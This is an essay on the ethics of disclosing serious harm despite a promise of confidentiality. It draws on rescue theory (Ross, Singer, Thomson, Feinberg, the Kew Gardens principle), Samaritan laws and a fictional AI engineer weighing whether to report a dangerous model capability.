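# The duty to report serious harm when no one else will, despite a promise of confidentiality

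## The problem and the argument in outline

A duty to report serious harm requires anyone who knows of a danger to others to tell someone who can act on it. The duty is usually clear and easy to fulfil, as when a person who smells gas calls the gas company. It becomes difficult when the person who knows of the danger has promised secrecy, and more difficult still when nobody else seems able or willing to prevent the harm. Therapists, doctors, lawyers, engineers and officials can all face this situation. Philosophers discuss the duty as part of the ethics of rescue and whistleblowing, while lawyers encounter it in negligence, contract and professional law.

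Three cases give an idea of the range.

A man attacks a woman in the street at night. A neighbour sees it from a window and has a telephone within reach. Every other window in the street is dark.

A patient tells his therapist that he is going to kill a woman, whom he names. The therapist believes him. The woman knows nothing about it, and what patients say in therapy is confidential. (The Supreme Court of California decided a case much like this one, *Tarasoff*, in 1976.)

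An engineer at an AI company tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks with hardly any human help. This is a dangerous capability, meaning an ability of an AI system that could contribute to large-scale harm. The company has told nobody outside. The engineer doubts that her managers will deal with the problem before release, and her contract forbids her to talk about it.

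The engineer is fictional, but people in roughly her position exist. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. These sources say many employees no longer think the most powerful unreleased models are safe to release. Both companies replied that they take the danger seriously. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's pointed to delays in training a recent model.

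The neighbour has promised nobody anything, sees the harm as it happens, and can help simply by making a phone call. Almost everyone thinks that he must make it. The therapist has made a promise, but he knows who is in danger and from whom. The engineer has made a promise too, and any injury depends on several things that may never happen: the company has to release the model or lose control of it, someone has to misuse it (or the model has to act on its own), and the defenders have to fail. Extending the firm judgement about the neighbour to her therefore takes an argument with several steps, each of which could fail.

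### The argument and where it can fail

1. A serious harm to other people is likely.
2. This person can help prevent it by disclosing what he or she knows.
3. No one else will prevent it.
4. The cost of disclosure to this person is not too high.
5. The confidentiality obligation does not defeat the duty to disclose.

Therefore this person must disclose.

The conclusion does not strictly follow yet, because someone could accept all five premises and answer that he has no duty to prevent a harm he did not cause. The argument also needs a principle of rescue: a person who can prevent a grave harm to others without too great a sacrifice, when no one else will, has a duty to do so even if he did not cause the danger. Few people would deny that principle in the neighbour's case. It is much less clear how far it extends beyond such cases, and a good part of the disagreement about the therapist and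 the engineer is over that question.

Objections to premise 1 are about evidence. The neighbour sees an attack, but the therapist hears words, which may be a plan or may be anger, and the engineer infers from test results what strangers will later do. She may be wrong, and the managers she thinks complacent may know something she does not. Insiders with similar access also disagree. Some of the people who spoke to Mills thought researchers could fix the problem of controlling the most advanced models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones entirely.

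Premise 2 can be doubted because disclosure may not help. The company may deny the story and release the model anyway. Disclosure may also make matters worse, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks is useful to people who want to do the same. In therapy, if patients learn that therapists pass on what they hear, dangerous patients may stay away, and then nobody will hear their threats.

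An objector to premise 3 can point to others who might act, such as a colleague, a regulator or the company itself. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024 from current and former employees of AI companies, makes a general claim similar to premise 3. It states, in a passage reproduced by Quartz, that as long as governments do not oversee the companies effectively, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". That may well be right, but it is weaker than what premise 3 requires. If thirty people know of a danger, each is among the few who could report it, and each can still wait for one of the others to do so.

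The objection to premise 4 grants that disclosure would be good but denies that it can be morally required. Whistleblowers often fare badly, whereas the neighbour would lose only a minute of his evening. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, mentions whistleblowers facing demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison.

Premise 5 distinguishes this problem from ordinary rescue. Here the objector appeals to the promise. The person gave it freely, other people relied on it, and a promise of secrecy is not worth much if it lapses whenever its maker sees a good reason to speak. Employees may also owe their firm loyalty, and many writers in the field assume that they do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Business Ethics*. Others reply that employment is only an exchange of labour for money, which leaves no room for loyalty. Even if they are right, the engineer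 signed a promise of secrecy, which a purely commercial bargain can contain.

The premises are not independent. A near-certain catastrophe can justify a heavier burden and outweigh a more solemn promise than a vague risk can, so whether a burden is "too high" in premise 4 depends on the risk described in premise 1. Assessing the five premises separately gives odd results in borderline cases. For instance, a small chance of a moderate harm would create the same duty as an imminent murder if both counted as "likely".

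### Duties, permissions and acts beyond duty

"Duty" in premise 5 means a pro tanto duty, one with real weight that a weightier duty can defeat. The idea owes most to the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971), who called such duties "prima facie." As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *William David Ross* (2010) explains, he regretted the phrase because it suggests a duty that only appears to be one. Ross named five basic duties of this kind: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return benefits, to promote the general good, and not to harm others. Each counts for or against an act, and what a person actually has to do depends on weighing them all.

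A would-be murderer asks where your friend is hiding. Kant held that lying is always wrong, but Ross thought that you may lie here because the lie does so much more good than harm. The duty not to lie still counts against the lie, but it is outweighed. On this view, a promise of confidentiality can also be outweighed, though it still counts against disclosure.

Ross did not give the five duties equal weight. He thought the duty to keep a promise generally outweighs the duty to promote the general good, and that only a substantial surplus of good justifies breaking one. So the engineer may not break her contract just because the public would be slightly better off knowing what she knows, but saving lives could justify it. Ross also held that the duty not to harm is weightier than the duty to do good. Much may therefore depend on whether her silence counts as failing to prevent a harm, as the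 neighbour's would, or as part of causing one, since she works on the model. No formula settles particular cases, and Ross did not claim to have one.

Showing that the engineer is permitted to disclose does not show that she has a duty to, which would make it wrong for her to keep quiet. People confuse the two, perhaps because in the neighbour's case nobody would ask whether he is allowed to call the police. Where there is a promise, the question of permission comes first, and showing that the promise no longer forbids disclosure answers only that question. Professional rules often grant only permission. In most American states, a lawyer who has reason to believe that a client may kill someone is free to reveal it but not required to. The business ethicist Richard De George, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draws a similar line. He holds that an employee may blow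 the whistle when this will prevent harm to society, but that whether she must do so also depends on how likely she is to succeed and what will happen to her.

An act that is good to do but not wrong to omit is supererogatory, from the Latin for paying out more than one owes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Supererogation* (2002), the modern debate began with a 1958 article by J. O. Urmson. In one of his examples, now standard, a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save others, though nobody could have blamed him for not doing so. Some philosophers make great sacrifice or risk part of the definition, while others object that small favours also go beyond duty and require almost no sacrifice. The cases that matter for disclosure are those involving great sacrifice or risk, and Boot asks whether, given what happens to whistleblowers, blowing the whistle is not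 beyond the call of duty altogether.

Calling whistleblowers heroes doesn't show that they had no duty to speak up. That would follow only if heroes always did more than they had to, but people also earn praise for doing their plain duty when fear makes it hard, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in the same entry. Disclosure would be supererogatory if premise 4 failed, and that has to be shown from the actual burdens of disclosure in the particular case.

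### Confidentiality and whistleblowing

A confidentiality obligation is a duty not to pass on certain information. It can come from a contract, like the engineer's, from a profession, like the therapist's, or from a relationship, as when someone tells a friend a secret. It usually leaves other kinds of action open. For example, the therapist can try to talk his patient out of the plan without telling anyone about it.

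Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure, outside the normal chain of command, of wrongdoing or danger in an organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five elements that are usually present: the person is an insider, the information is not public, it concerns illegal or immoral activity, the report avoids the usual chain of command, and the aim is to solve the problem. Boot defines reporting more broadly, to include reports within the organisation as well as those to supervisory authorities and the media, though he adds that going to the media raises the most ethical questions.

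The neighbour is not a whistleblower by any of these definitions, because he is not an insider. The therapist is not one in the ordinary sense either, because the danger comes from his patient and his clinic has done nothing wrong. The engineer easily meets four of the five elements but may not meet the one about illegal or immoral activity. Building a dangerous model may break no law, and her managers may honestly believe they are handling it well. The words "or danger" therefore belong in the definition. Without them, it would exclude one of the harder cases, that of an employee who knows of a serious hazard but can't identify a wrongdoer.

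### Two senses of "last resort"

Premise 3 is often stated as "she is the last resort", which can mean either that no one else who could prevent the harm will do so, or that all less drastic ways of preventing it than disclosure have failed or would fail. The phrase has the first meaning in the Kew Gardens principle, which holds that need, proximity, capability and being the last resort together create a duty to help. It has the second meaning when writers on whistleblowing call going public a last resort.

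Whether the engineer is the last person able to act is a separate question from whether disclosure outside the company is the last step available. Suppose she found the capability last night, working alone, and nobody else knows. Nothing will happen unless she acts, so she is the last person able to act. But she has not yet told the company's safety team or its board, so going to a newspaper is far from the last step available. Now suppose that three months later a dozen colleagues know. They have gone to the safety team, the chief executive and the board, all of whom refused to act, and one of them has an appointment with a regulator tomorrow and intends to keep it. Disclosure outside the company is now the last step available, but the engineer is no longer the last person able to act.

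Being the last person able to act bears on whether she in particular must do something. What she must do depends partly on whether disclosure is the last step available. This matters for premise 5, because a danger does not override her promise if she could remove the danger without breaking it. On the first night, her duty is to tell the safety team in the morning, which does not break her promise. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that she must go to the press because nobody else knows, or that she must be the one to act because everything inside has been tried.

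She also does not have to try every other option first, because an option that would plainly fail, or take longer than the danger allows, does not count as available.

### Moral duty, legal duty and legal protection

Whether a person ought to report is a separate question from whether the law requires her to, and from whether the law protects her if she does. The answer to any one of these questions can be yes when the answers to the other two are no.

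In most of the common-law world the neighbour has a moral duty and no legal one. Weinrib (1980), in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*, described the position as one that no observer would have difficulty outlining: unless a special relationship links the person in danger to the possible rescuer, there is no duty to rescue. He traced the rule to the law's distinction between inflicting harm and failing to prevent it. Steel, in *Rationalising Omissions Liability in Negligence*, states the same general rule for the tort of negligence, with various exceptions. (Several American states do have statutes that require some help to a person in danger. Prosecutors rarely use them.)

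Ashton (2009), in *Rescuing the Hero*, observes that Anglo-American law imposes so few duties of this kind that it leaves a large moral realm in which a citizen may act heroically or simply stand by. If the law required more, fewer rescues would count as heroic. This fairly describes how the law affects the way we talk, but acts that the law leaves optional can still be morally required. The realm includes both a soldier's leap onto a grenade and a neighbour's phone call, and the phone call is a duty whether or not the law requires it.

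The law can impose a duty to report even where no serious harm is involved. Accountants in the United Kingdom must tell the tax authorities about certain lawful tax-saving schemes that the authorities do not already know of. If accountants have a moral duty to do this, it is only because the law requires it.

Legal protection is separate from any legal or moral duty to report. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate. An employee who reports a trivial breach of a safety rule may be protected even though she had no legal or moral duty to report it. The engineer could have a moral duty to speak but no legal duty, and no protection if the law in her jurisdiction covers only reports of crimes and her company has committed none.

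Protection can still change what she is morally required to do, through premise 4. If speaking would end her career, doing so may be heroic, and she may be blameless if she stays silent. If she has legal protection that works in practice, the same disclosure may mean only some unpleasant months, which is much less than people can reasonably be required to bear when lives are at stake. A supererogatory act has then become a duty, although the danger and the promise have not changed.

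## The duty to rescue a stranger and its limits

A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. He can wade in and pull her out, and it will cost him nothing worse than muddy clothes. Almost everyone agrees that he must do it. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, used this case to support an argument about the refugees who were then dying in East Bengal:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
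2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent much of this suffering and death by giving money, and they can give a great deal before they sacrifice anything comparable.

Therefore they ought to give, and it is wrong of them not to.

The second premise is the strong, very demanding version of Singer's principle of rescue. His moderate version requires us to prevent something very bad only if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Both versions require the rescue in the pond case, because muddy clothes hardly matter. They differ when helping requires sacrificing something that does matter. The strong version requires a person to keep giving until a further gift would cause him and his dependents as much suffering as it relieved, while the moderate version lets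 him stop much earlier. Singer thought the strong version was correct and used the moderate one only to show that even a weak principle would change how people live. In a later postscript, he agreed with a critic, John Arthur, that the moderate version makes the duty too easy to avoid.

Neither version gives any weight to distance. Singer granted that we may know better how to help people nearby, but he thought a stranger's death mattered just as much ten thousand miles away. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* disputes this with a variation on the pond. Suppose the passer-by is hurrying to catch a weekly plane to Africa, where a famine relief operation will stall without him. If he must still save the child, his duty must come from his direct encounter with someone in danger, not just from a duty to prevent as much harm as possible. A follower of Singer can answer that the passer-by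 should catch the plane, which most people would find shocking, or that he can't be sure the operation depends on him, which avoids the question.

### What a decent person must do

Thomson's *A Defense of Abortion* (1971) had set a much lower limit a year earlier. In her example you wake up to find that strangers have kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself before he recovers. If his recovery takes nine months, you may leave. If it takes an hour and does your health no harm, you ought to stay, and it would be indecent to refuse.

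Thomson denied that the violinist has a right to use another person's kidneys, even for an hour. She found the idea that a person's rights fade as they get harder to respect shocking. She thought someone who refuses the hour is callous but not unjust, like a boy who eats his own box of chocolates while his small brother watches.

Thomson used the term Minimally Decent Samaritan for a person who does only what decency requires. A Good Samaritan goes out of his way to help, at some sacrifice to himself, and a Splendid Samaritan risks his life. Her test case was the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which thirty-eight people reportedly saw or heard without helping. (*Am I My Brother's Keeper* (Yamen, Carr and Bartholomew, 2019) notes that later accounts dispute both the number of witnesses and how much they saw or heard.) Thomson held that none of them had to run out and face the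 killer, but that decency required at least a call to the police, and their failure to make one was monstrous.

Some libertarians ask for less still. They hold that, apart from special relationships, our only moral claim on other people is that they leave us alone, so omissions wrong no one. On this view, the man who lets the child drown has only withheld a benefit from her. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg replied in *Harm to Others* (1984) that this fails to distinguish two kinds of benefit. A gift of a thousand dollars makes a stranger better off than she was. Pulling her out of a pond only returns her to the condition she was in before she fell, and leaving her there lets her drop far below it. Feinberg thought she has a right to be saved from that when the rescue involves no unreasonable risk, cost or inconvenience, so a bystander who does nothing wrongs her. *Feinberg and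 the Failure to Act* (2005) reports his conclusion that the criminal law may punish a random bystander who fails to attempt such an easy rescue.

Feinberg's case is weaker on causation. He tried to explain the duty of rescue through the duty not to cause harm, so he needed the bystander's inaction to be a cause of the death. *The Legitimacy and Limits of Punishing "Bad Samaritans"* (2021) restates the philosopher Eric Mack's objection that if failures to act are causes, any limit on which failures count seems arbitrary. Everyone who might have been walking by the pond but was at home would be a cause of the drowning. Feinberg could count only the failures of people who ought to have acted, but then his account of causation would assume the duty it was meant to explain. The objection does not affect his point about benefits. The child stands to lose her life and the man his dry shoes, which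 is reason enough for a duty whether or not his inaction would be a cause of her death.

Thomson and Feinberg disagree about whether the child has a right, but they largely agree about what the man must do. Thomson wrote that a complaint of indecency is no less grave than one of injustice. Whether the child has a right matters more to whether other people may force the man to help. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* treats rescue as a duty of justice that third parties may enforce. For example, if a strong swimmer sits watching a bather drown, someone who can't swim may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea to make him help.

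### How much a rescue may cost

Most writers accept a duty of easy rescue. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* reports a general understanding that the duty holds only when the burden on the rescuer is significantly less than the harm the victim faces, and adds that it is difficult to be more precise. By that standard, a rescuer who will probably die in saving one stranger does more than duty requires, so his act is supererogatory.

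Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"*, traces the limit on duties to aid to the worry that, once we admit such duties, they threaten to take over our lives. A person can usually respect the duty not to harm by minding his own business, but there is always somebody else to help. J. O. Urmson, and Henry Sidgwick before him, gave a different reason for a limit. They thought a basic moral code must not go too far beyond what ordinary people can manage, or people will stop complying with it.

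Singer answered that this last argument concerns only what we should demand of others, and leaves open what each of us ought to do. That seems right, since a rule can be correct even if it is too strict to demand of others. But Thomson's objection was that you have your own life to lead, not that people would fail to comply, so Singer's answer does not address it. Singer denied that we may give our interests extra weight because they are ours, since he thought moral judgement has to be impartial. If he is right, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save several comrades may have done only his duty. Few people believe that, which is a strong reason to think that a rescuer's own life counts for something extra in deciding what he must do.

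### From one injury to thousands of deaths

A van driver stops below a dam and sees water coming through a crack. His phone has no signal, and nobody else will pass that night. He can warn the dam's keeper by driving an hour back up the road, but he will miss a delivery and lose his job, because he is on a final warning. He will need about a year to find another job that pays as well.

Giving the warning requires the same sacrifice from the driver in every version, but the harm varies. In the mildest version, the water will knock over one angler, who will break his wrist. In the others, it will drown the angler, ten campers, or five thousand people in the town below. In every version, the driver knows which harm the water will do, and his warning would prevent it.

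None of the accounts requires him to turn back for the broken wrist. The wrist will heal in weeks and his loss will last a year, so even Singer's strong version excuses him.

The accounts disagree when the angler will die. The strong version requires the driver to help, because a job is not comparable in importance to a life. The rule that the sacrifice must be significantly less than the harm gives the same answer. The moderate version lets him drive on, because a year's income is morally significant by almost anyone's standards. Thomson's view is hard to apply here. She says nobody has to make large sacrifices to keep another person alive, but her examples are an hour and nine months in bed, and losing a job falls somewhere between them.

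Even with five thousand lives at stake, the moderate version lets the driver go on his way, since he would be giving up exactly what he would have given up for the angler, and that is very hard to accept. Thomson's view has the same result if losing a job counts as a large sacrifice and her limit stays the same however many lives are at stake. But she was writing about saving one person, and nothing she says commits her to ignoring how many could be saved.

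Some philosophers compare the rescuer's loss with each victim's loss separately, without adding the victims' losses together. T. M. Scanlon reasons in roughly this way. Melkevik's *Against Samaritan Laws* quotes him as saying that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when the sacrifice is slight or even moderate. If losing the job is a moderate sacrifice, the driver must turn back for the angler, and the larger number of people in the town does not strengthen that duty. If it is more than moderate, he need not turn back for the angler or, strictly, for the town, because no one in the town stands to lose more than the angler did.

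The case of the town suggests that the number of lives matters, but it can't matter in simple proportion. Suppose the driver would die if he gave the warning. Singer's strong version would still require him to give it to save five thousand people, and probably to save ten, but most of us would consider this heroic rather than required. The most plausible view is that the limit on what he must sacrifice rises with the number of lives at stake, but much more slowly than that number. Losing a job is then well within the limit for a town, and probably for one life too. Losing his own life may be beyond it in both cases. These conclusions rest on judgements about cases, and people who don't share those judgements will put the limit elsewhere.

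### Creating a danger and failing to stop it

The driver did not cause the crack. If he had caused it by backing his van into the dam, his job would be a poor excuse for leaving the angler to drown.

Philosophers dispute how much this difference matters in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, believe doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all their opponents disagree. The line between the two is also hard to draw. *Liability for Nonfeasance* gives the example of a motorist who fails to brake and hits a pedestrian. Not braking is an omission by itself, but it is also what makes his driving negligent. The engineer at the AI company is in some ways closer to the motorist than to the man at the pond, although she may have contributed little to the danger.

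The common law relies heavily on the distinction. A New Hampshire judge of the 1890s imagined a man who could safely lift a small child off a railway track but does not. In a passage that Ashton reproduces, the judge wrote that such a man might be a "moral monster" but would owe no damages and would have committed no crime. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), Bigan taunted Yania into jumping into a deep trench and did nothing while Yania drowned. The Pennsylvania court held that Yania was responsible for his own actions and that Bigan had no duty to save him. In 2017 five Florida teenagers filmed and mocked a disabled man, Jamel Dunn, as he drowned. None of them called for help, and the state did not prosecute them over his death, as the criminal law treatise *§ 9.06 Omissions* records.

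*Criminal Liability for Omissions* (2000) mentions the main exceptions to the rule: a person must rescue someone he put in danger, someone he agreed to rescue, or a close family member such as his child. An English case of 1983 illustrates the first. A man fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction because he had created the danger and then failed to do what he could to stop it.

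A person can also take on responsibility for strangers through work. In 1902 an English court convicted a railway gatekeeper of manslaughter. He had gone to lunch without closing the gate, and a train hit a cart and killed a man. The gatekeeper's contract was with the railway company, but it gave him a duty to protect people on the road.

### Laws that require ordinary people to help or report

French and German law require everyone to help people in danger, within limits. Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code punishes a person who deliberately fails to help someone in peril when he could do so, either himself or by calling for help, without risk to himself or others. The maximum penalty is ordinarily five years in prison and a fine of €75,000. The same article punishes a person who deliberately fails to prevent certain crimes when he could do so safely by acting at once. Section 323c of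 the German Criminal Code applies to accidents and emergencies and allows up to a year in prison. It requires a person to help only when it is reasonable to expect him to, in particular when he can do so without considerable danger to himself and without violating other important duties.

Under section 138 of the German criminal code, anyone who receives credible information that someone is planning a listed crime, such as murder, robbery or arson, must tell the authorities or the threatened person while there is still time to prevent it. The maximum penalty for failing to do so is five years in prison. Special rules apply to clergy and some professionals. The section covers only planned crimes, so someone who knows that a factory may explode because its owner is careless has no duty under it, however many people live nearby.

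American statutes are fewer and milder. Vermont requires anyone who knows that another person is exposed to grave physical harm to give reasonable assistance, unless helping would endanger the rescuer or interfere with important duties owed to others, or others are already helping. The maximum penalty is a $100 fine. Minnesota also requires reasonable assistance. Massachusetts requires witnesses to report certain serious crimes, and Rhode Island has a law that applies to people present during a rape. As of 2009, ten states required people at least to notify the police or seek aid for strangers in some emergencies. Kaufman's database, *Bad Samaritan Laws*, contains more than 200 past, present or proposed statutes from around the world.

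Good figures on enforcement are hard to find. Ashton wrote that American states had enforced their statutes rarely, if ever, but she relied on a newspaper report from 1997. Melkevik says that European countries normally do not enforce theirs either, but gives no source. European countries do sometimes enforce them. In 2016 a man collapsed in a bank lobby in Essen, Germany, and several customers stepped over him. He later died. The authorities identified the customers from security footage and fined them several thousand euros. Prosecutors did not charge a customer who had phoned the emergency services. In Denmark, a woman received a year in prison in 2014 for abandoning another woman who was stuck in a bog and died of exposure.

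Liberals have long objected to laws that require people to rescue strangers. A ban on harming people leaves a citizen free to do whatever else he likes, whereas a duty to rescue requires him to take a particular action at a moment he did not choose. Melkevik defends the objection with Adam Smith's distinction between justice, which the state may enforce, and beneficence, which it may only recommend. Smith compared justice to the pillar that holds up a building and beneficence to an ornament. Melkevik also argues that these laws are inefficient and let some people buy their way out of rescuing.

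One reply is that an easy rescue takes very little liberty from the rescuer, while the victim may lose her life and with it all her liberty. Weinrib went further, arguing that a duty of easy rescue in emergencies fits the common-law doctrines that best express individual liberty. Critics also ask where the duty would end. Feinberg's answer was to punish only clear cases. Thomson, too, sharply distinguished laws requiring minimal decency from laws requiring people to be Good Samaritans, and called the latter highly improper. The appeal to Smith depends on rescue belonging to beneficence, which anyone who thinks the drowning child has a right to help will deny.

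The dispute is only about law. Melkevik says that you should obviously save the child.

### When the rescue consists in telling someone

Telling someone is usually the least demanding kind of rescue. Yamen and colleagues argue that, now that most people carry phones, the law should hold liable anyone who fails to report an ongoing event that is injuring someone. A person who reports from a safe place rarely faces the physical danger that excuses a bystander under French or German law. If reporting harms the person who does it, the harm tends to come afterwards and from other people, as when an employer dismisses them. For most reports, the van driver's lost job is therefore a better guide than the soldier's death to how much sacrifice the duty can require.

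A report also prevents harm only if someone else acts on it. The man at the pond can lift the child out himself, but a caller needs an operator who believes him and an ambulance that arrives in time. He may have little reason to make a large sacrifice to report a harm if nobody who could act will listen, but if they will, he can prevent a harm that he could never have stopped alone.

Warnings can protect people whom the speaker will never meet. Singer's view has no difficulty including them, but *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* ties rescue to a direct physical encounter, so the duty would not normally extend to unknown people in other cities. Yet someone who sees a fire on a distant hillside should plainly report it. Some writers explain such duties as part of what citizens owe one another, so whoever sees the fire acts on behalf of the community. *The Nature and Limits of the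 Duty of Rescue* rejects this explanation of rescue because a traveller has just as strong a duty to save a stranger abroad. The explanation may work better for reporting, in which case there could be a duty to report even if the duty to rescue in the pond case does not extend to distant strangers.

A person who reveals a secret may also be giving up something that is not entirely his own, since someone else entrusted it to him, whereas the man at the pond ruins his own clothes. Singer's strong principle allows for this, because he counted doing something wrong in itself as a possible sacrifice. A broken promise can therefore weigh against a rescue, as a lost job can. Vermont's statute makes an exception for important duties owed to others, and section 323c has a similar one. Neither text settles whether a promise of confidentiality is important enough when someone's life is in danger.

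## What makes someone the last resort

The man at the pond and the driver below the dam are each the only one who knows of the danger. In most cases, though, colleagues, neighbours or officials also know of it, or may know, and each can hope that somebody else will deal with it. This makes it hard to tell whether premise 3 is true, and even harder to say how the others' inaction affects one's own duty.

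### The Kew Gardens principle

The usual starting point for deciding who is the last resort is *The Ethical Investor* (1972), a book about university shareholdings. In the late 1960s American students began to object to companies in which their universities owned shares, for instance over apartheid or the manufacture of anti-personnel weapons. John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann led a seminar at Yale on what a university should do about this, and the book came out of it. They held that companies must at least avoid causing social injury and correct any they have caused. They also thought, as Mundheim reports in *The University as a Shareholder and Investor in Publicly Held Corporations*, that no shareholder may stay silent while the company inflicts such injury. But a university with a few thousand shares in a polluting company has hardly caused the pollution, so they needed a principle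 for harms that other people cause.

The Kew Gardens principle has four criteria. Need is how badly someone requires help, and greater need means greater responsibility if the other criteria stay the same. Proximity mostly means knowing about the need, rather than being physically close. People near an attack are at fault for doing nothing because being near lets them know about it. A deaf neighbour who heard nothing is not to blame, but a man on another continent is responsible if he alone knows that someone is seriously ill and he can telephone a doctor. Proximity also covers some people who do not know but should have looked, such as the sick person's neighbours. Capability means that the person can do something that one could reasonably expect of them. A witness to a stabbing is expected to call the police, but not to step in front of the knife. Last resort means that a person becomes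 more responsible as it becomes less likely that anyone else will help.

*The Ethical Investor* treats last resort as the least useful of its four criteria for a duty to help. In a city or a large company, a person can seldom tell who else knows and who else could respond, and if everyone waits to find out, nobody helps. The book concludes that the other three criteria, need, proximity and capability, together create a presumption in favour of acting. When all three are present, a person therefore can't excuse doing nothing by saying they weren't sure they were the last resort.

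In *The University Portfolio and Social Responsibility*, Peat (1973) reduced the principle to doing whatever one can about a social injury when nobody else will, however futile the effort may appear. He also complained that the argument for it relied heavily on a mere metaphor and passed too lightly over causation. His summary is unfair about futility, since the capability criterion excuses people who can't do anything useful. His complaint about the metaphor is stronger, because a street attack has one victim, lasts a few minutes and has an obvious remedy. A university deciding how to vote its shares is in a very different position, as is an employee who knows of a hazard.

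A later dispute about business and human rights raised much the same question. John Ruggie, the United Nations special representative on the subject, denied that companies are responsible for every abuse by someone over whom they have influence. He said that this would assume "can implies ought" and would invite manipulation. Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, replied that influence does create responsibility under four conditions: the company has a morally significant connection to the victim or the abuser, it can make a difference, it can do so at an acceptable cost, and the threat is serious enough. These conditions overlap heavily with need, proximity and capability, and they partly answer Ruggie's objection because the ability to help is never sufficient by itself. They don't include being the last resort, but Wood treats responsibility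 as a matter of degree, so it could grow as other helpers drop out.

### What happened in Kew Gardens

The principle is named after the part of Queens, New York, where Winston Moseley murdered Kitty Genovese early on 13 March 1964, the case that Thomson used. Two weeks later, the *New York Times* reported that thirty-eight witnesses had watched him stalk and stab her in three attacks over more than half an hour, and that nobody had telephoned the police until she was dead. Simon, Powers and Gunnemann supposed that each of the thirty-eight had taken comfort in the presence of the other thirty-seven.

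Much of that story is wrong. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, checked it against the trial transcripts and research by a local lawyer, Joseph De May. There were two attacks, not three. Five witnesses from the flats overlooking the street testified. Three had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none of those three reported seeing the stabbing. One saw two people standing close together, not fighting, and went back to bed. Another shouted and scared Moseley off. Genovese then got up and walked slowly and unsteadily round the corner, out of their sight. The second attack took place in a stairwell, where only one known witness, Carl Ross, could have seen it.

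Ross telephoned a neighbour, Sophie Farrar, who called the police and hurried to Genovese's side. Genovese was still alive when the police arrived. Decades later, other residents claimed to have called the police after the first attack, and a man who was fifteen at the time of the murder swore that his father had done so. Manning and colleagues do not treat these claims as proof, but they point out that there was no 911 number in 1964 and that officers at the local station were reportedly curt with callers.

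These corrections do not clear everyone. Charles Skoller, an assistant district attorney at the time, thought that more than thirty-eight people might have heard the screams, and said that the prosecution kept two witnesses out of court because their conduct was so horrible that it could have distracted the jury. Bibb Latané, who was among the psychologists prompted by the murder to study bystanders, called the exact number of witnesses a small "t" truth (Macmillan Learning, 2014). The principle does not depend on that number. But the corrections do change what most of the neighbours can fairly be blamed for. Someone who sees an attacker run away and the victim walk off has some reason to think that the danger has passed. If these neighbours failed, they failed to find out what was going on. There is little evidence that each of them recognised a murder and left it to the others to act.

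### Whether being last creates the duty

Suppose five people stand around a pond while a child drowns, and none of them helps. On one view, being the last resort creates the duty, so no particular person has to help as long as someone else will. On another, all five have the duty from the moment they see the child, and it lapses for the other four once one of them goes in. On this second view, being the last resort only means that a duty everyone had now falls on one person.

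On either view, all five do wrong when none of them acts. Each is a last resort even though the other four could also have helped, because they were not going to. So none of the five can excuse himself by pointing to the others.

The two views differ on what bystanders must do before anyone knows how the rest will act. If the duty does not exist yet, a bystander may look away and hope someone else helps, but if all five already have it, each must at least watch the others, ask, and be ready to go in, since otherwise he can't know whether his duty has lapsed. The latter view fits how people judge such cases, since they think a man who walks off while four strangers are still hesitating has behaved badly, even if one of them dives in a moment later. So being the last resort mostly concentrates on one person a duty that all five already had.

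The duty to act doesn't always fall on everyone equally at first, however. Whoever caused the danger should normally act before others, and so should a person whose job it is to act. Everyone else may wait for them, but only while waiting is safe. If a lifeguard is on duty, for example, swimmers may leave a rescue to her and need to go in only if she is asleep or refuses.

### Taking up the slack

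When the people who should act refuse, the burden falls on someone else, who may reasonably ask why she should bear the consequences of their failure. Philosophers call this the problem of taking up the slack.

Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), argued that the duty to promote other people's good is a joint project, which can't demand more of a person when others fail to comply than it would if everyone complied. On this view, if a hundred pounds from each of a million people would end a famine, each owes a hundred pounds, even when half of them give nothing and people starve. Singer had considered a similar argument in 1972 and rejected it. If everyone in his position gave £5, there might be enough for the refugees, but it doesn't follow that he owes only £5 when he knows that most people will give nothing. He also thought it absurd that a man should be less obliged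 to save a drowning child because other people are standing around doing nothing.

If two children are in the pond and two men are on the bank, each man's fair share is to rescue one child. If one man leaves, Murphy's limit would allow the other to pull out one child and go home with the second still in the water. Hardly anyone would accept that. The limit is more plausible for charity, where the need is endless and making up for what others don't give could take over a generous person's life.

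David Miller took a middle position in *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011). He argued that someone who has done her fair share does not owe more as a matter of justice, though she may still have humanitarian reasons to help. Anja Karnein replied in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014) that fairness is an issue among the people who ought to help. The willing rescuer can complain about the one who left, but can't use that unfairness to justify refusing the victim, who has treated nobody unfairly. Karnein seems to be right about emergencies, since the second child had no say in which of the men would walk away.

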